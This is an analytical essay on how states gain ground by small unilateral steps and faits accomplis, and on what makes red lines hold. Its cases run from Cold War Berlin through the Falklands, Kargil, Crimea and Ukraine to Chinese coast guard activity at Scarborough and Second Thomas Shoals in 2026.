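In September 1961 Kennedy sent Clay back to Berlin as his special representative. Clay blamed American commanders for letting Western rights erode during the year. He began with a small unilateral step at Steinstücken, a village of 190 people that belonged to the American sector but lay entirely inside East German territory. East German guards controlled the road to it. Clay flew there by helicopter on 21 September and returned the next day with military policemen, three of whom stayed. The Americans then flew out seven East German refugees who had been stranded there. Trauschweizer writes that Norstad feared such probes might start a war, but the East Germans would have had to attack an American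 helicopter to stop them, which they did not do.

Clay expected the next dispute to be over passports. Since 1945, Western officials in cars with official plates had driven into East Berlin without showing identification, by custom rather than written agreement. Showing papers to East German guards would be a step toward recognizing East Germany, so Clay wanted to force the Soviets to take public responsibility for the border.

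He proposed sending tanks through any barrier and keeping them just inside East Berlin until the Soviets restored American entry rights. The tanks would pull back if Soviet forces confronted them. On 18 October the White House approved a milder version, set out in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission at Berlin*. If the East Germans closed the Friedrichstrasse crossing (Checkpoint Charlie) with a physical barrier or unacceptable demands for papers, two or three tanks could break through and then withdraw at once.

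Four days later East German police stopped Lightner and his wife on their way to the opera in East Berlin. The couple refused to show their papers, and armed American soldiers eventually escorted Lightner past the police on foot. A Soviet officer came to the checkpoint, admitted that the East Germans had exceeded their authority and promised that it would not happen again. On 24 October the East Germans turned back two more American cars. It is still unclear whether the Soviet officer meant what he said and the East Germans ignored him.

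Ten American tanks arrived at the crossing on 25 October according to Trauschweizer, or on 26 October according to the AlliiertenMuseum's *The second Berlin crisis 1958 to 1962*. On 27 October ten Soviet tanks moved up to face them, and the two sides stayed there for sixteen hours. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, arranged a way out through a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington. The Soviet tanks withdrew on 28 October, and the American tanks did too.

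Trauschweizer thinks Clay got what he wanted, because by sending tanks the Soviets showed publicly that they, not the East Germans, were in charge. He also thinks Kennedy learned that he could confront the Soviets without automatically starting a war. But the original dispute was about identity papers, and the East Germans made progress on that. Kennedy settled for making Soviet officials identify themselves too, which Clay opposed because it set a precedent. According to an official account held by the National Archives, in the end only American personnel in uniform could still enter East Berlin without showing identification to the East German police. Civilian officials such as Lightner had lost that privilege, which the American tanks had been sent to defend.

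### Booking the air corridors

In February 1962 the Soviets asked to reserve every altitude up to 7,000 feet in the Frankfurt air corridor to Berlin for three hours and twenty minutes, and up to 7,500 feet in the other two corridors for four hours. They did not go as far as disputing the Western right to fly to Berlin, which would have meant rejecting the 1945 agreement. Soviet aircraft had often held maneuvers in the corridors before, but the Soviets had only informed the other powers and had not asked for exclusive use, according to *Soviet "Booking" Of Air Space Defied* (1962) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

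If the Western controllers had agreed, the Soviets would have had a precedent for closing the corridors at scheduled times. The controllers replied that each Soviet flight had to follow the four-power rules like any other. *Berlin Air Route Claim Rejected* (The Press, 1962) reported that for seventeen years those rules had required separate notice and safety clearance for every flight.

The Western powers sent formal protests on 13 and 15 February. On 1 March Rusk wrote to the American ambassador in Moscow that he was disturbed by the Soviets' willingness to stir up such a volatile area, but noted that they had gone no further than threats and limited harassment (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1962). He thought they were at least partly trying to put pressure on the Berlin talks by showing how fragile Western access was.

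Clay wanted fighters to escort the airliners, but the White House preferred Norstad's more cautious approach. Trauschweizer writes that the Soviets and the West eventually agreed to keep the corridors open above 10,000 feet and closed below. That would have been a serious loss for the West, but it is hard to reconcile with Western airliners' continued use of the lower altitudes until Germany was reunified. The Soviets had shown again that they could interfere with the corridors, but they don't seem to have gained the right to reserve them.

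### Counting soldiers on the autobahn

The disputes of 1963 were over whether American soldiers had to climb down from their trucks at Soviet checkpoints. Troops in large convoys usually did, which made them easier to count, but the Americans regarded this as a courtesy. On 10 October Soviet officers at Marienborn, on the border with West Germany, stopped American convoys and demanded that everyone dismount. (The National Archives dates the first incident to 9 October.) Their stated reason was to check that the trucks had not picked up anyone escaping from East Germany. The troops refused, and the Soviets released the last convoy on 12 October.

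If the American soldiers had dismounted on demand, the loss would have been too small to justify a crisis, but the Soviets would have turned a courtesy into an obligation. They could then have asked to look inside the trucks. The Americans made their position harder to defend by dismounting only when a convoy carried 31 or more men besides the drivers and assistant drivers, and refusing otherwise because guards could easily count a smaller group in its seats. Senior Soviet officials may not have known about this practice until the Americans told them during the October dispute.

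On 16 October the Soviets held a British convoy of nine trucks and 28 men for nine hours because the men would not get down to be counted, then let it through, according to Papers Past's *British Trucks To Use Berlin Autobahn Again*. In early November they held up another American convoy. A group of 22 men in ten trucks followed and passed Marienborn in twenty minutes without dismounting, but The Press (1963) reported that this did not test Soviet intentions, because men in small convoys had never dismounted.

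American officials disagreed about whether anyone in Moscow had planned the October incident. The embassy in Moscow thought mid-level officers in Germany had started it and were confused about the American procedure. The mission in Berlin thought it was deliberate. The State Department suggested in a message for NATO governments (*Memorandum From the Department of State to the Mission*, Office of the Historian) that the checkpoint commander at Marienborn might have acted first and his superiors then supported him. It still held Moscow responsible for a continuing effort to win "small unilateral advantages" by "nibbling away" at Western rights.

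This seems right even if the embassy's account was correct. A government doesn't have to order every small encroachment if its officers know it will back them when they succeed, and it can disown them when they fail. In late September, according to a report in the National Archives (1963), East German police had detained an American traveler on the autobahn for about 85 minutes, until two Soviet officers arrived and let him go. When an American officer protested, the Soviet commander at the Babelsberg checkpoint, near West Berlin, said he knew nothing about it and asked where the two Soviet officers had come from.

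By November, Time's *Foreign Relations* concluded that the harassment was no longer plausibly a junior officer's mistake. *Autobahn Crises, October-November 1963* says the incidents nearly caused a third world war, which is hard to reconcile with the State Department's judgment that the Soviets had not intended a major confrontation in October. *Autobahn Crises* also reports that the crisis ended with the two sides agreeing on a written procedure for convoys, and that they had no other major dispute on the road for the rest of the Cold War.

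## Later cases, from the Falklands to the South China Sea

Unlike the Berlin disputes, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Pakistan's occupation of the heights above Kargil in 1999 led to wars. Both governments expected the defender to accept the loss, but had to give up what they had taken within three months of the defender finding out.

### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina had long claimed the Falklands, a British colony in the South Atlantic with about 1,800 inhabitants. It had some reason to think Britain would tolerate a seizure. In 1976 Argentina set up a military station on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island far to the southeast, and British governments protested but left it there. In 1981 Britain announced that it would withdraw the one naval ship it regularly kept in the region, and it was also planning to sell an aircraft carrier.

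The Argentine military government, led by General Leopoldo Galtieri, meant to take the Falklands with as little bloodshed as possible and then negotiate while holding them. Its troops landed on 2 April 1982 with orders to avoid killing the small garrison of British marines, and they killed none. Galtieri later said he had thought a British military response very unlikely. He also expected the United States, which he was helping against left-wing movements in Central America, to stay neutral.

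A British fleet sailed three days after the landing, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. About 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen died. The United States eventually supplied Britain with missiles and fuel.

Galtieri was right that British governments had attached little value to the islands while they held them, but he underestimated how much a British government would risk to get them back. Prospect theory predicts this difference. The islands were also a poor target for a fait accompli because they had a garrison and a population that wanted to remain British. The timing was poor too, since Britain would have had fewer ships to send if Argentina had waited another year or two. Argentina had planned to act later in the year, but hurried after a quarrel in March over Argentine scrap-metal workers who raised their flag on South Georgia, another British island.

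### Kargil, 1999

The Line of Control divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. In the winter of 1998–99 Pakistani soldiers crossed it and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops left empty every year because of the cold. Some of the posts overlooked the road that supplied Indian forces farther north. India discovered the soldiers in early May. Pakistan said they were Kashmiri militants.

The Pakistani generals had in mind India's occupation of the Siachen Glacier in 1984. The glacier lay beyond the point where the two countries had marked the line, and Pakistan had never managed to dislodge the Indian troops. The generals appear to have expected that India couldn't retake the heights before the next winter. Because both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the generals also thought that frightened foreign governments would press for a ceasefire, leaving Pakistan with its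 gains.

Foreign governments were frightened, but they pressed Pakistan to leave. India attacked uphill with infantry, artillery and aircraft and lost more than 500 soldiers, but its government forbade its forces to cross the Line of Control. This put the burden of escalation back on Pakistan, which could hold the heights only by widening the war and admitting that the soldiers were its own. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington and agreed on 4 July to withdraw.

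Pakistan's generals had assumed that India would have to either accept the seizure or start a general war, but India could fight a limited war on its own side of the line. The generals had also pretended that their men were militants, which made the seizure less provocative at first but later made it harder for Pakistan to reinforce them.

### Spanish Florida, 1810–1819

Maass presents two successful campaigns in *Salami Tactics*. In the earlier one, the United States took Florida from Spain. In 1810 President James Madison sent a single agent to encourage the settlers of West Florida to rebel. Rebels captured the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the district. Mobile surrendered to American forces in 1813 without a fight.

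Madison could also disown his agents when it suited him. In 1812 George Mathews gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized Amelia Island in East Florida. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida to fight the Seminoles and seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. President James Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his orders, then treated the collapse of Spanish authority as a reason for Spain to sell Florida.

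Spain couldn't risk a war, because much of its American empire was in revolt and the European powers had refused to help. John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, warned the Spanish negotiator that Spain might soon have no Florida left to give. Spain ceded Florida in 1819. In return, the United States agreed to pay up to $5 million of its own citizens' claims against Spain and accepted a firm boundary that left Texas on the Spanish side. Six years later, as president, Adams had his envoy ask newly independent Mexico to move that boundary.

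The seizures ended in a treaty that Spain signed under threat. American troops couldn't seize legal title, but each fort they took made it harder for Spain to refuse to sell.

### Georgia and Crimea

Maass's other case study is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. Russia had funded much of the budget of South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, and had given its residents Russian passports. In August 2008, after separatist attacks, Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, ordered an assault on the region. Russia invaded and in five days detached both South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region. Its troops later moved border fences farther into Georgia at night.

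The fences are a clear example of salami tactics, but the invasion is less clearly one. Russia defeated Georgia's army, so the invasion was closer to brute force toward Georgia. It was also a fait accompli toward the United States, which Maass treats as Russia's rival. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait was similar in both respects. The Bush administration flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else.

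In February 2014 protesters drove Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, from power. Russian soldiers without insignia then set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine and seized the peninsula's parliament, airports and military bases. President Vladimir Putin said the soldiers were local self-defense groups and only later admitted that Russian troops had backed them. The new Ukrainian government told its forces not to resist, partly because it feared giving Russia a pretext for a larger invasion. Colas counts one Ukrainian casualty.

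Putin expected that neither Ukraine nor the United States would fight for Crimea, and he was right. Maass thinks Putin probably expected sanctions and went ahead because nobody was likely to reverse the seizure. Russia kept its naval base at Sevastopol, and Putin's approval rating rose by about 20 points to over 80 percent. But he probably underestimated the economic damage. Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, and Putin could not have known in March 2014 that the price of oil was about to collapse.

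Maass believes Yanukovych's fall surprised Putin, so Crimea was probably not a step in a prepared campaign. Maass also chose both of his cases because they fit his model closely. They show that a young republic and a modern autocracy can use the same methods for similar reasons, but not how often those methods succeed.

### What the 2022 invasion says about slicing

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The mild response to its seizure of Crimea may have encouraged Putin to try to take the whole country, but he waited eight years, during which Ukraine's army became much stronger.

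The more persuasive explanation is that slicing no longer gave Russia what it wanted most, influence over Ukraine's government. Maass wrote shortly before the invasion that the annexation and the separatist war in eastern Ukraine had halted Ukraine's progress toward joining NATO. They made membership harder, but they also turned Ukrainians against Russia and removed many of the most pro-Russian voters from Ukraine's elections. In 2019 Ukraine wrote the goal of NATO membership into its constitution. Taking another district would have made the rest of the country even more hostile.

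Russia could still have taken only a slice of Ukraine in early 2022. In January President Joe Biden said publicly that the NATO allies might disagree about how to respond to a "minor incursion." On 21 February Putin recognized the two separatist republics in eastern Ukraine and ordered troops into them. Germany suspended a new gas pipeline from Russia, but the other sanctions were limited at first. If Putin had wanted only more land, he could have stopped there and waited for the allies to disagree about their response, but on 24 February he sent an army toward Kyiv.

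Inkstick Media's *Beneath the State* takes Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Western arms that followed, as a warning that even a great power can overreach. But an attempt to replace a country's government is better described as brute force than as an overly large salami slice. Putin may still have hoped to present the United States and Europe with a fait accompli by installing a new government in Kyiv before they had agreed on a response. Ukraine's resistance gave them time to agree on one.

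### Arming Ukraine by degrees

The United States also moved in small steps. Partly for fear of a war between Russia and NATO, Biden at first refused Ukraine several weapons that he later approved. In June 2022 the United States sent guided rocket launchers, but with rockets that could reach only about 50 miles. It promised Patriot air defense missiles that December and tanks in January 2023, and in the summer of 2023 it let allies supply F-16 fighters. Longer-range missiles arrived that autumn, and in November 2024 Biden let Ukraine fire them into Russia.

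These deliveries took no territory, so they were not faits accomplis in Altman's sense, but they similarly left Russia to choose between accepting them and attacking a NATO country to stop them. Supporters of the gradual approach argue that no single delivery changed enough to justify that risk, whereas sending everything at once might have. By 2024 Ukraine was using weapons that would have seemed reckless to provide in early 2022.

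Critics reply that Russia would not have attacked NATO in either case, and that the delays gave it time to adapt. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained repeatedly that weapons came too late. By the time Ukraine received its first Western tanks in 2023, Russia was already building deep defensive lines in the south. Colas had similarly argued by June 2022 that the West had already crossed many of Russia's declared red lines without a response, which implied that Russia lacked either the ability or the will to enforce them.

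Russia's restraint can't settle this argument, because both sides would expect it. It also doesn't fully show weakness, because Russia did respond to the last of these steps. In November 2024 it published a looser nuclear doctrine and fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, which Putin described as an answer to the strikes on Russian territory. The critics have a stronger case about the delay itself. Small steps give the opponent time to prepare, and in a war people die during that time.

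### Drones and fighters over NATO countries

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot several down. Ten days later, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace over the Gulf of Finland, according to Estonia and NATO. Poland and Estonia each asked for formal consultations with their allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern border.

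Few people dispute that the drones were Russian or that they crossed into Poland. Polish leaders said Russia had sent them deliberately. Russia's defense ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said electronic jamming had driven some drones off course. The number of drones and how far some flew make a simple accident hard to believe, but neither proves who gave an order. Russia denied that its fighters had entered Estonian airspace at all.

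Responsibility for other incidents was even less certain. Later that September, unidentified drones forced Copenhagen's airport to close for several hours. Denmark's prime minister said she could not rule out Russia, but the Danish authorities did not publish proof of who had flown the drones.

If these flights were deliberate, they were probes. Even if they were accidents, Russia would learn from them how quickly NATO's fighters arrive and which governments want to play the matter down. A probe that gained no ground could still do harm by getting the allies used to intrusions they would once have treated as a crisis.

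### China's claims and the artificial islands

China claims nearly all of the South China Sea, including parts of the exclusive economic zones of five Southeast Asian countries. (A coastal state controls the fishing and minerals in its zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from its coast.) China presents itself as the defender, describing its patrols as law enforcement and claiming "indisputable sovereignty" over the islands and adjacent waters. Its coast guard repeated that claim in Global Times' *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel* (2026). Colas thinks China's historical evidence convinces few people abroad but still signals how much the territory matters to its leaders. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled in a case brought by the Philippines that China's sweeping claims had no legal basis. China rejects the ruling.

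China has sometimes simply occupied a reef, as it did at Mischief Reef in 1995. Zhang (2019) lists that occupation among China's coercive acts. From late 2013, Chinese dredgers turned Mischief Reef and six other reefs into artificial islands. Three of the seven now have runways long enough for military aircraft.

In a 2002 declaration, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had promised not to settle uninhabited reefs and islands. But China already had outposts on all seven reefs, so building on them didn't clearly break that promise. China also appears to have judged that no government would attack a dredger, and none did. China's coast guard and fishing militia now use the islands as bases, hundreds of miles from the mainland.

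### Scarborough Shoal

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reef and rocks about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island of Luzon. On 10 April 2012, sailors from a Philippine warship boarded Chinese boats there and tried to arrest the crews for illegal fishing. Two Chinese government ships moved in between (Wang 2012), and a standoff of about two months followed. China also restricted imports of Philippine bananas.

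Each side could see the other as the challenger. In *The 2012 Scarborough Shoal Standoff*, Wong (2024) argues that the Philippines started the crisis and that China escalated it with "reactive assertiveness." The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research project in Washington, agrees that the Philippines probably helped trigger the standoff by sending a warship instead of a coast guard vessel.

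According to Wang, the two governments agreed on 5 June to withdraw their official vessels from the lagoon. Philippine ships left the area later that month, but Chinese ships stayed and have controlled access ever since. Many people in the Philippines and the United States believe that China broke a deal to withdraw. SCSPI, a Chinese research group, disputes this in *Huangyan Dao* (the shoal's Chinese name). Either way, the Philippines could have returned only by force, and the United States did not offer to help. *Learning the Lessons of Scarborough Reef*, in The National Interest, reports that Chinese officials and commentators soon began to speak of a "Scarborough Model" for acquiring disputed territory.

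China has since tightened its hold on the shoal. In September 2025 it declared a nature reserve there. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, measured the Chinese coast guard's presence in ship-days, where one ship-day is one ship present for one day.

| Period | Chinese coast guard ship-days at Scarborough |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 516 |
| 2025 | 1,099 |
| January–June 2026 | 933 |

Philippine government ships averaged 43 ship-days a month in the first half of 2026, against 156 for the Chinese coast guard. These figures come from ships' tracking signals, and satellite images show that some ships had theirs switched off.

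In May 2026 the Philippines found a floating platform, six meters on each side, inside the lagoon. It protested, and China called the platform a temporary research facility and removed it by 17 June. Several other floating objects remained, including two buoys from the previous October. Sato points out that China has done all this without crossing the "traditional red lines" of building a permanent structure or reclaiming land. The platform may have been a probe, since it was easy to remove and China had an innocent explanation ready, but a real research project would have looked much the same.

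### Second Thomas Shoal

In 1999 the Philippines made a small unilateral move of its own by deliberately running an old warship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground at Second Thomas Shoal. It has kept troops aboard ever since. China says the Philippines repeatedly promised to tow the ship away. The grounding was a fait accompli that China could reverse only by force. The ship is also a tripwire, because the United States has said it must defend the Philippines if its forces come under armed attack, including in the South China Sea.

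China has instead put pressure on the boats that supply the troops. NewsDay's *China, the Philippines and the real lesson of Second Thomas Shoal* describes how Chinese forces moved from lasers to water cannon and ramming, until on 17 June 2024 they boarded a Philippine navy boat and injured members of its crew. The Philippines had been publicizing each incident, a policy called "assertive transparency," while continuing to negotiate. The two governments reached a provisional arrangement on supplies in July 2024. Lokmat Times reports the argument that China accepted it because it could not get its way by coercion without unacceptable consequences. That is plausible, since the troops are still there, but China also had reason to fear that the next clash would kill someone.

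A few weeks later the Philippines did worse at nearby Sabina Shoal, where it had anchored its largest coast guard ship. China blocked the ship's supplies, and in September 2024 the ship returned home with a dehydrated and apparently malnourished crew, according to the Quincy Institute's *A Philippine Withdrawal Hardly Marks the End*. The *Sierra Madre* is a stronger commitment because it can't sail away.

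The arrangement held for 15 supply missions. Then, on 20 July 2026, the crews of small Chinese and Philippine boats fought near the *Sierra Madre*. The Philippine military said that a Chinese boat had circled the outpost taking pictures and that its crew had beaten a Filipino sailor on the head with a wooden baton (Gomez 2026, *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor in disputed shoal*). The Chinese coast guard said that Philippine dinghies had rammed its boat and that the Filipinos had struck first, with oars and sticks (Dang 2026, *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal*).

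On 24 September Chinese ships turned back a supply mission, the first time they are publicly known to have done so since the arrangement began (Venzon 2026, *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024*). Nobody was hurt. The Philippines called the mission legitimate and humanitarian. Chinese experts say the arrangement requires the Philippines to report each mission in advance and get China's permission (Fan 2026, *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao*). Manila denied in 2024 that it had agreed to give notice or to let China inspect the cargo.

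A delivery reached the Philippine troops on 21 October. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026) said that it took place "with approval from the Chinese side" and that China's coast guard had verified the ship and watched the whole process. The Philippines lost nothing material. But if its deliveries come to need China's approval in practice, it will have made a concession similar to the one Western commanders refused to make in Berlin in 1948, when Soviet officers wanted to inspect their trains.

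### The position in late 2026

The Philippines hoped to conclude a code of conduct for the South China Sea while it chaired ASEAN in 2026, but failed to do so. Governments have been negotiating the code for more than two decades. In November the Philippine foreign minister said that the parties had provisionally agreed on about 80 percent of the text, but not on whether the code would be legally binding, according to AsiaOne's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026). ASEAN's members also disagree among themselves about which waters the code should cover. In the meantime, ASEAN and China reaffirmed the 2002 declaration, according to Galaura (2026) in *ASEAN, China reaffirm 2002 South China Sea pact*.

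On 5 December a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at the *Teresa Magbanua*, the Philippine ship that had left Sabina Shoal in 2024. The Philippine ship had approached a Chinese research vessel more than 100 nautical miles off the northwestern Philippines. According to ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026), the confrontation took place in a relatively new area, closer to the main Philippine islands than earlier ones. The Philippines said the vessel was doing illegal research in its exclusive economic zone. China said the vessel was working in Chinese waters and that the Philippine ship had threatened its safety.

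China seems to expect that the United States will not treat water cannon and collisions as an armed attack, and so far it has been right. But its gains also led the Philippines to give American forces access to four more bases in 2023, three of them in northern Luzon, facing Taiwan. If keeping American forces away from Taiwan matters more to China than the shoals do, its small steps may have left it worse off.

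## What makes a threshold or red line hold against small steps

China has tightened its hold on Scarborough Shoal without building on it or shooting anyone. Altman's *Advancing Without Attacking* (2018) analyzes how states in a crisis gain ground in this way, without crossing the other side's red lines, to avoid a test of which side is more willing to fight.

The most important of these lines is the one against using force. *By Fait Accompli* (Hakse 2019), a study of Russia's war in Ukraine, summarizes Altman's reasoning that no state can live with an enemy that feels free to attack it, so states threaten to fight back against any attack. An attack removes the clearest limit on violence, and the defender feels it has to retaliate to discourage further attacks. Each side therefore has good reason not to fire first, which favors a challenger that has already moved in.

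The restraint sometimes fails. By Altman's count, nuclear-armed states have fought each other twice, both times over a small piece of ground. China and the Soviet Union fought over Zhenbao, a river island, in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999.

### Four weaknesses in a red line

Altman names four weaknesses that a challenger can exploit. A line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

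A line is arbitrary if nothing sets it apart from the points on either side of it. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent purity, far below the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. No physical change in the uranium marks that limit. Iran enriched to about 4.5 percent in 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement, and to 20 and then 60 percent in 2021. No single increase brought an open military attack, and Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's enrichment sites until June 2025.

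A line is imprecise if the two sides can read it differently. Israel had promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, during talks about selling Israel fighter jets, American officials asked what "introduce" meant. They thought possessing a weapon counted. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought Israel would have to test or announce one. Israel got the jets and has never announced a weapon.

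A red line that blocks only one route to a goal leaves another open. In the 1970s the United States pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant that would have let Pakistan extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. France backed out in 1978, but by then Pakistan was working on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb.

If a line is unverifiable, the defender can't show that the challenger crossed it. After its unmarked soldiers took Crimea, Russia worked through local separatists in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, which let it deny involvement. In Hakse's account, Russia could no longer plausibly deny its part once Ukrainian militias and volunteers fought back and it had to send in hundreds of its own troops to save the separatists.

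In territorial disputes, the gaps are often visible on a map. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* identifies two kinds of geographical gray area: islands that lie between two countries' main territories and stretches of border that are not clearly settled.

Each of these weaknesses needs a different repair. The defender can move an arbitrary line to a more obvious place, define an imprecise one, extend an incomplete one and send inspectors to check an unverifiable one. But some repairs work against each other. A ban on "permanent structures" at a shoal is more precise than a ban on "changing the situation" there, but it doesn't cover a floating platform.

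### Precise lines and vague lines

A challenger that knows exactly where a line is can safely go right up to it. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. The line meant that Iran must not finish making enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms. Iran kept its stockpile below that amount, partly by converting some of the uranium to another chemical form, but it also installed thousands more centrifuges. The line held, but Iran could soon enrich uranium much faster.

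Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to set the red line. It finds the same mistake in Cold War debates about the nuclear balance, which paid too little attention to what Soviet leaders wanted. The criticism is fair, though a government can measure kilograms of nuclear material more easily than it can establish another government's aims.

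The best-known example used to warn against precise lines, Dean Acheson's speech of January 1950, is weaker evidence than it seems. Acheson, then US secretary of state, described an American defense perimeter in Asia that seemed to leave out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and many people have blamed the speech. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, cites documents in which Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen." Acheson had also said that the United Nations would resist aggression in the region.

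Small steps also help a challenger when the line is vague, because they limit how far it can overshoot. Suppose a defender will respond at some level between 0 and 10, and the challenger thinks every level equally likely. If the challenger goes straight to 5, it has a 50 percent chance of provoking a response. Five steps of 1 carry the same total risk, because the chance is one in ten at the first step, one in nine at the second if the first drew no response, and so on. But with small steps the challenger crosses the line by no more than 1, and it can still apologize and step back. If the defender also gets used to each new level, so that its limit moves up, the total risk falls below 50 percent.

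Governments like vague lines partly because they can ignore a violation without openly breaking their word. Of course, the challenger knows this too.

Altman has argued from the Cuban missile crisis that a defender often does best to be clear about what it forbids and vague about how it will respond. In September 1962 Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. Soviet leaders knew what he was ruling out, but not whether to expect a protest, a blockade or an invasion. The deployment was already under way and they went ahead with it, so the warning came too late to be a good test of this approach. Being vague lets the defender choose a response that fits the violation, but the challenger may expect a mild one.

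Altman warns that even a clear declaration doesn't always work. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, note that an adversary can ignore red lines, though they don't think governments should stop declaring them.

### Sharp divisions and occasional overreaction

Schelling looked for lines that are hard to cross in small steps. In an earlier book, which Hakse quotes, he observed that people hold out at a conspicuous boundary because they ask, "If not here, where?" A river can be such a boundary, and so can a ban on any use of nuclear weapons. A limit of ten nuclear weapons could not, because using eleven is hardly worse than using ten.

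Borders are conspicuous too, which may be one reason why states seldom take small pieces of territory from the same rival repeatedly. Altman's data since 1918 include only a few cases that resemble salami tactics, including China and India around 1959–62, Ecuador and Peru over many decades, and the rival claimants in the Spratly Islands. But the data cover only territory that changed hands, so they would leave out a campaign of longer patrols, checkpoint rules or harassment of supply boats, where the divisions are less sharp.

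A conspicuous line may also be in the wrong place. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said he would reconsider military intervention in Syria's civil war if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" were moved or used. Chemical weapons are easy to distinguish from other weapons, but a 2013 Carnegie Endowment commentary called the distinction arbitrary and morally questionable, since conventional weapons had already killed more than 70,000 people in two years.

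Obama's wording also turned a sharp division between no use and any use into a question of quantity. By June 2013 American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and the United States promised more help to the rebels. On 21 August a much larger attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them, and then accepted a Russian proposal that Syria give up its chemical weapons. A line at "none" would have been clearer, but he would have had to act on the first small and doubtful report or concede that a little was tolerable.

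Schelling also suggests in *The Art of Commitment* that where no sharp division exists, a country that can't always honor its commitments in detail may benefit from a reputation for "being occasionally unreasonable." If it can't set reliable tripwires everywhere, "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may partly serve the same purpose.

Suppose that each small step gains the challenger 1 point, and that a response takes back that gain and makes the challenger lose another 20 points. If the defender responds at random to one step in twenty, the challenger gains 19 points and loses 20 on average over twenty steps, so it would do better not to take any.

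Random enforcement works well for ticket inspectors, who don't risk starting a war when they fine a passenger. A government that overreacts to small steps at random may punish a real accident, frighten its allies or set off the fight it wanted to avoid. It may also struggle to follow through, because the step it has chosen to punish will be as trivial as the ones it ignored, and a government that decides case by case will be tempted to ignore that one too.

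The West's outsized response to East Germany's 1960 travel decree came closest to testing the idea in Berlin. The quiet year that followed is mildly encouraging, but this is only one case, and East Germany closed the border afterward.

### Tripwires

Reiter and Poast doubt the reasoning behind tripwires, which is that public anger and concern for the country's reputation would force a government to respond to its soldiers' deaths. The deaths of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led to no public demand for a larger intervention, and the government eventually withdrew its troops both times. In the autumn of 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation.

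The surveys that Reiter and Poast review on this question give mixed results. In an experiment by Michael Tomz, people read about a president who threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more if they also read that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward asked more directly about troops stationed abroad and found effects that were small, limited to certain situations, or absent.

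Even an attacker that expects a response may go ahead if it can seize the territory and dig in before reinforcements arrive. Reiter and Poast's main evidence is Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, Kim said there might be 20,000, and Stalin refused. By September North Korea put the number between 500 and 2,400. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion, insisting that it be quick so the Americans would not have time to "come to their senses."

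But between Stalin's two decisions, the Soviet Union had also tested its first atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. The Americans still in South Korea were mostly advisers rather than combat troops, so the case is weak evidence of what effect a battalion would have had. The United States did intervene within days, which suggests that Stalin misjudged the American response, rather than that a small presence had no effect on that response.

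Reiter and Poast also argue that a large British force in Belgium could have prevented the First World War, because Germany's plan depended on crossing Belgium quickly. This may be right, but Britain had no troops there, so the case isn't evidence of how a small force would have performed.

They also question the standard example of success, the West Berlin garrison. In their reading, Soviet and East German records show no discussion of invading West Berlin, even as a contingency, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter. This weakens confident claims about Berlin but doesn't settle the matter, because officials may not discuss an option that everyone already considers too dangerous.

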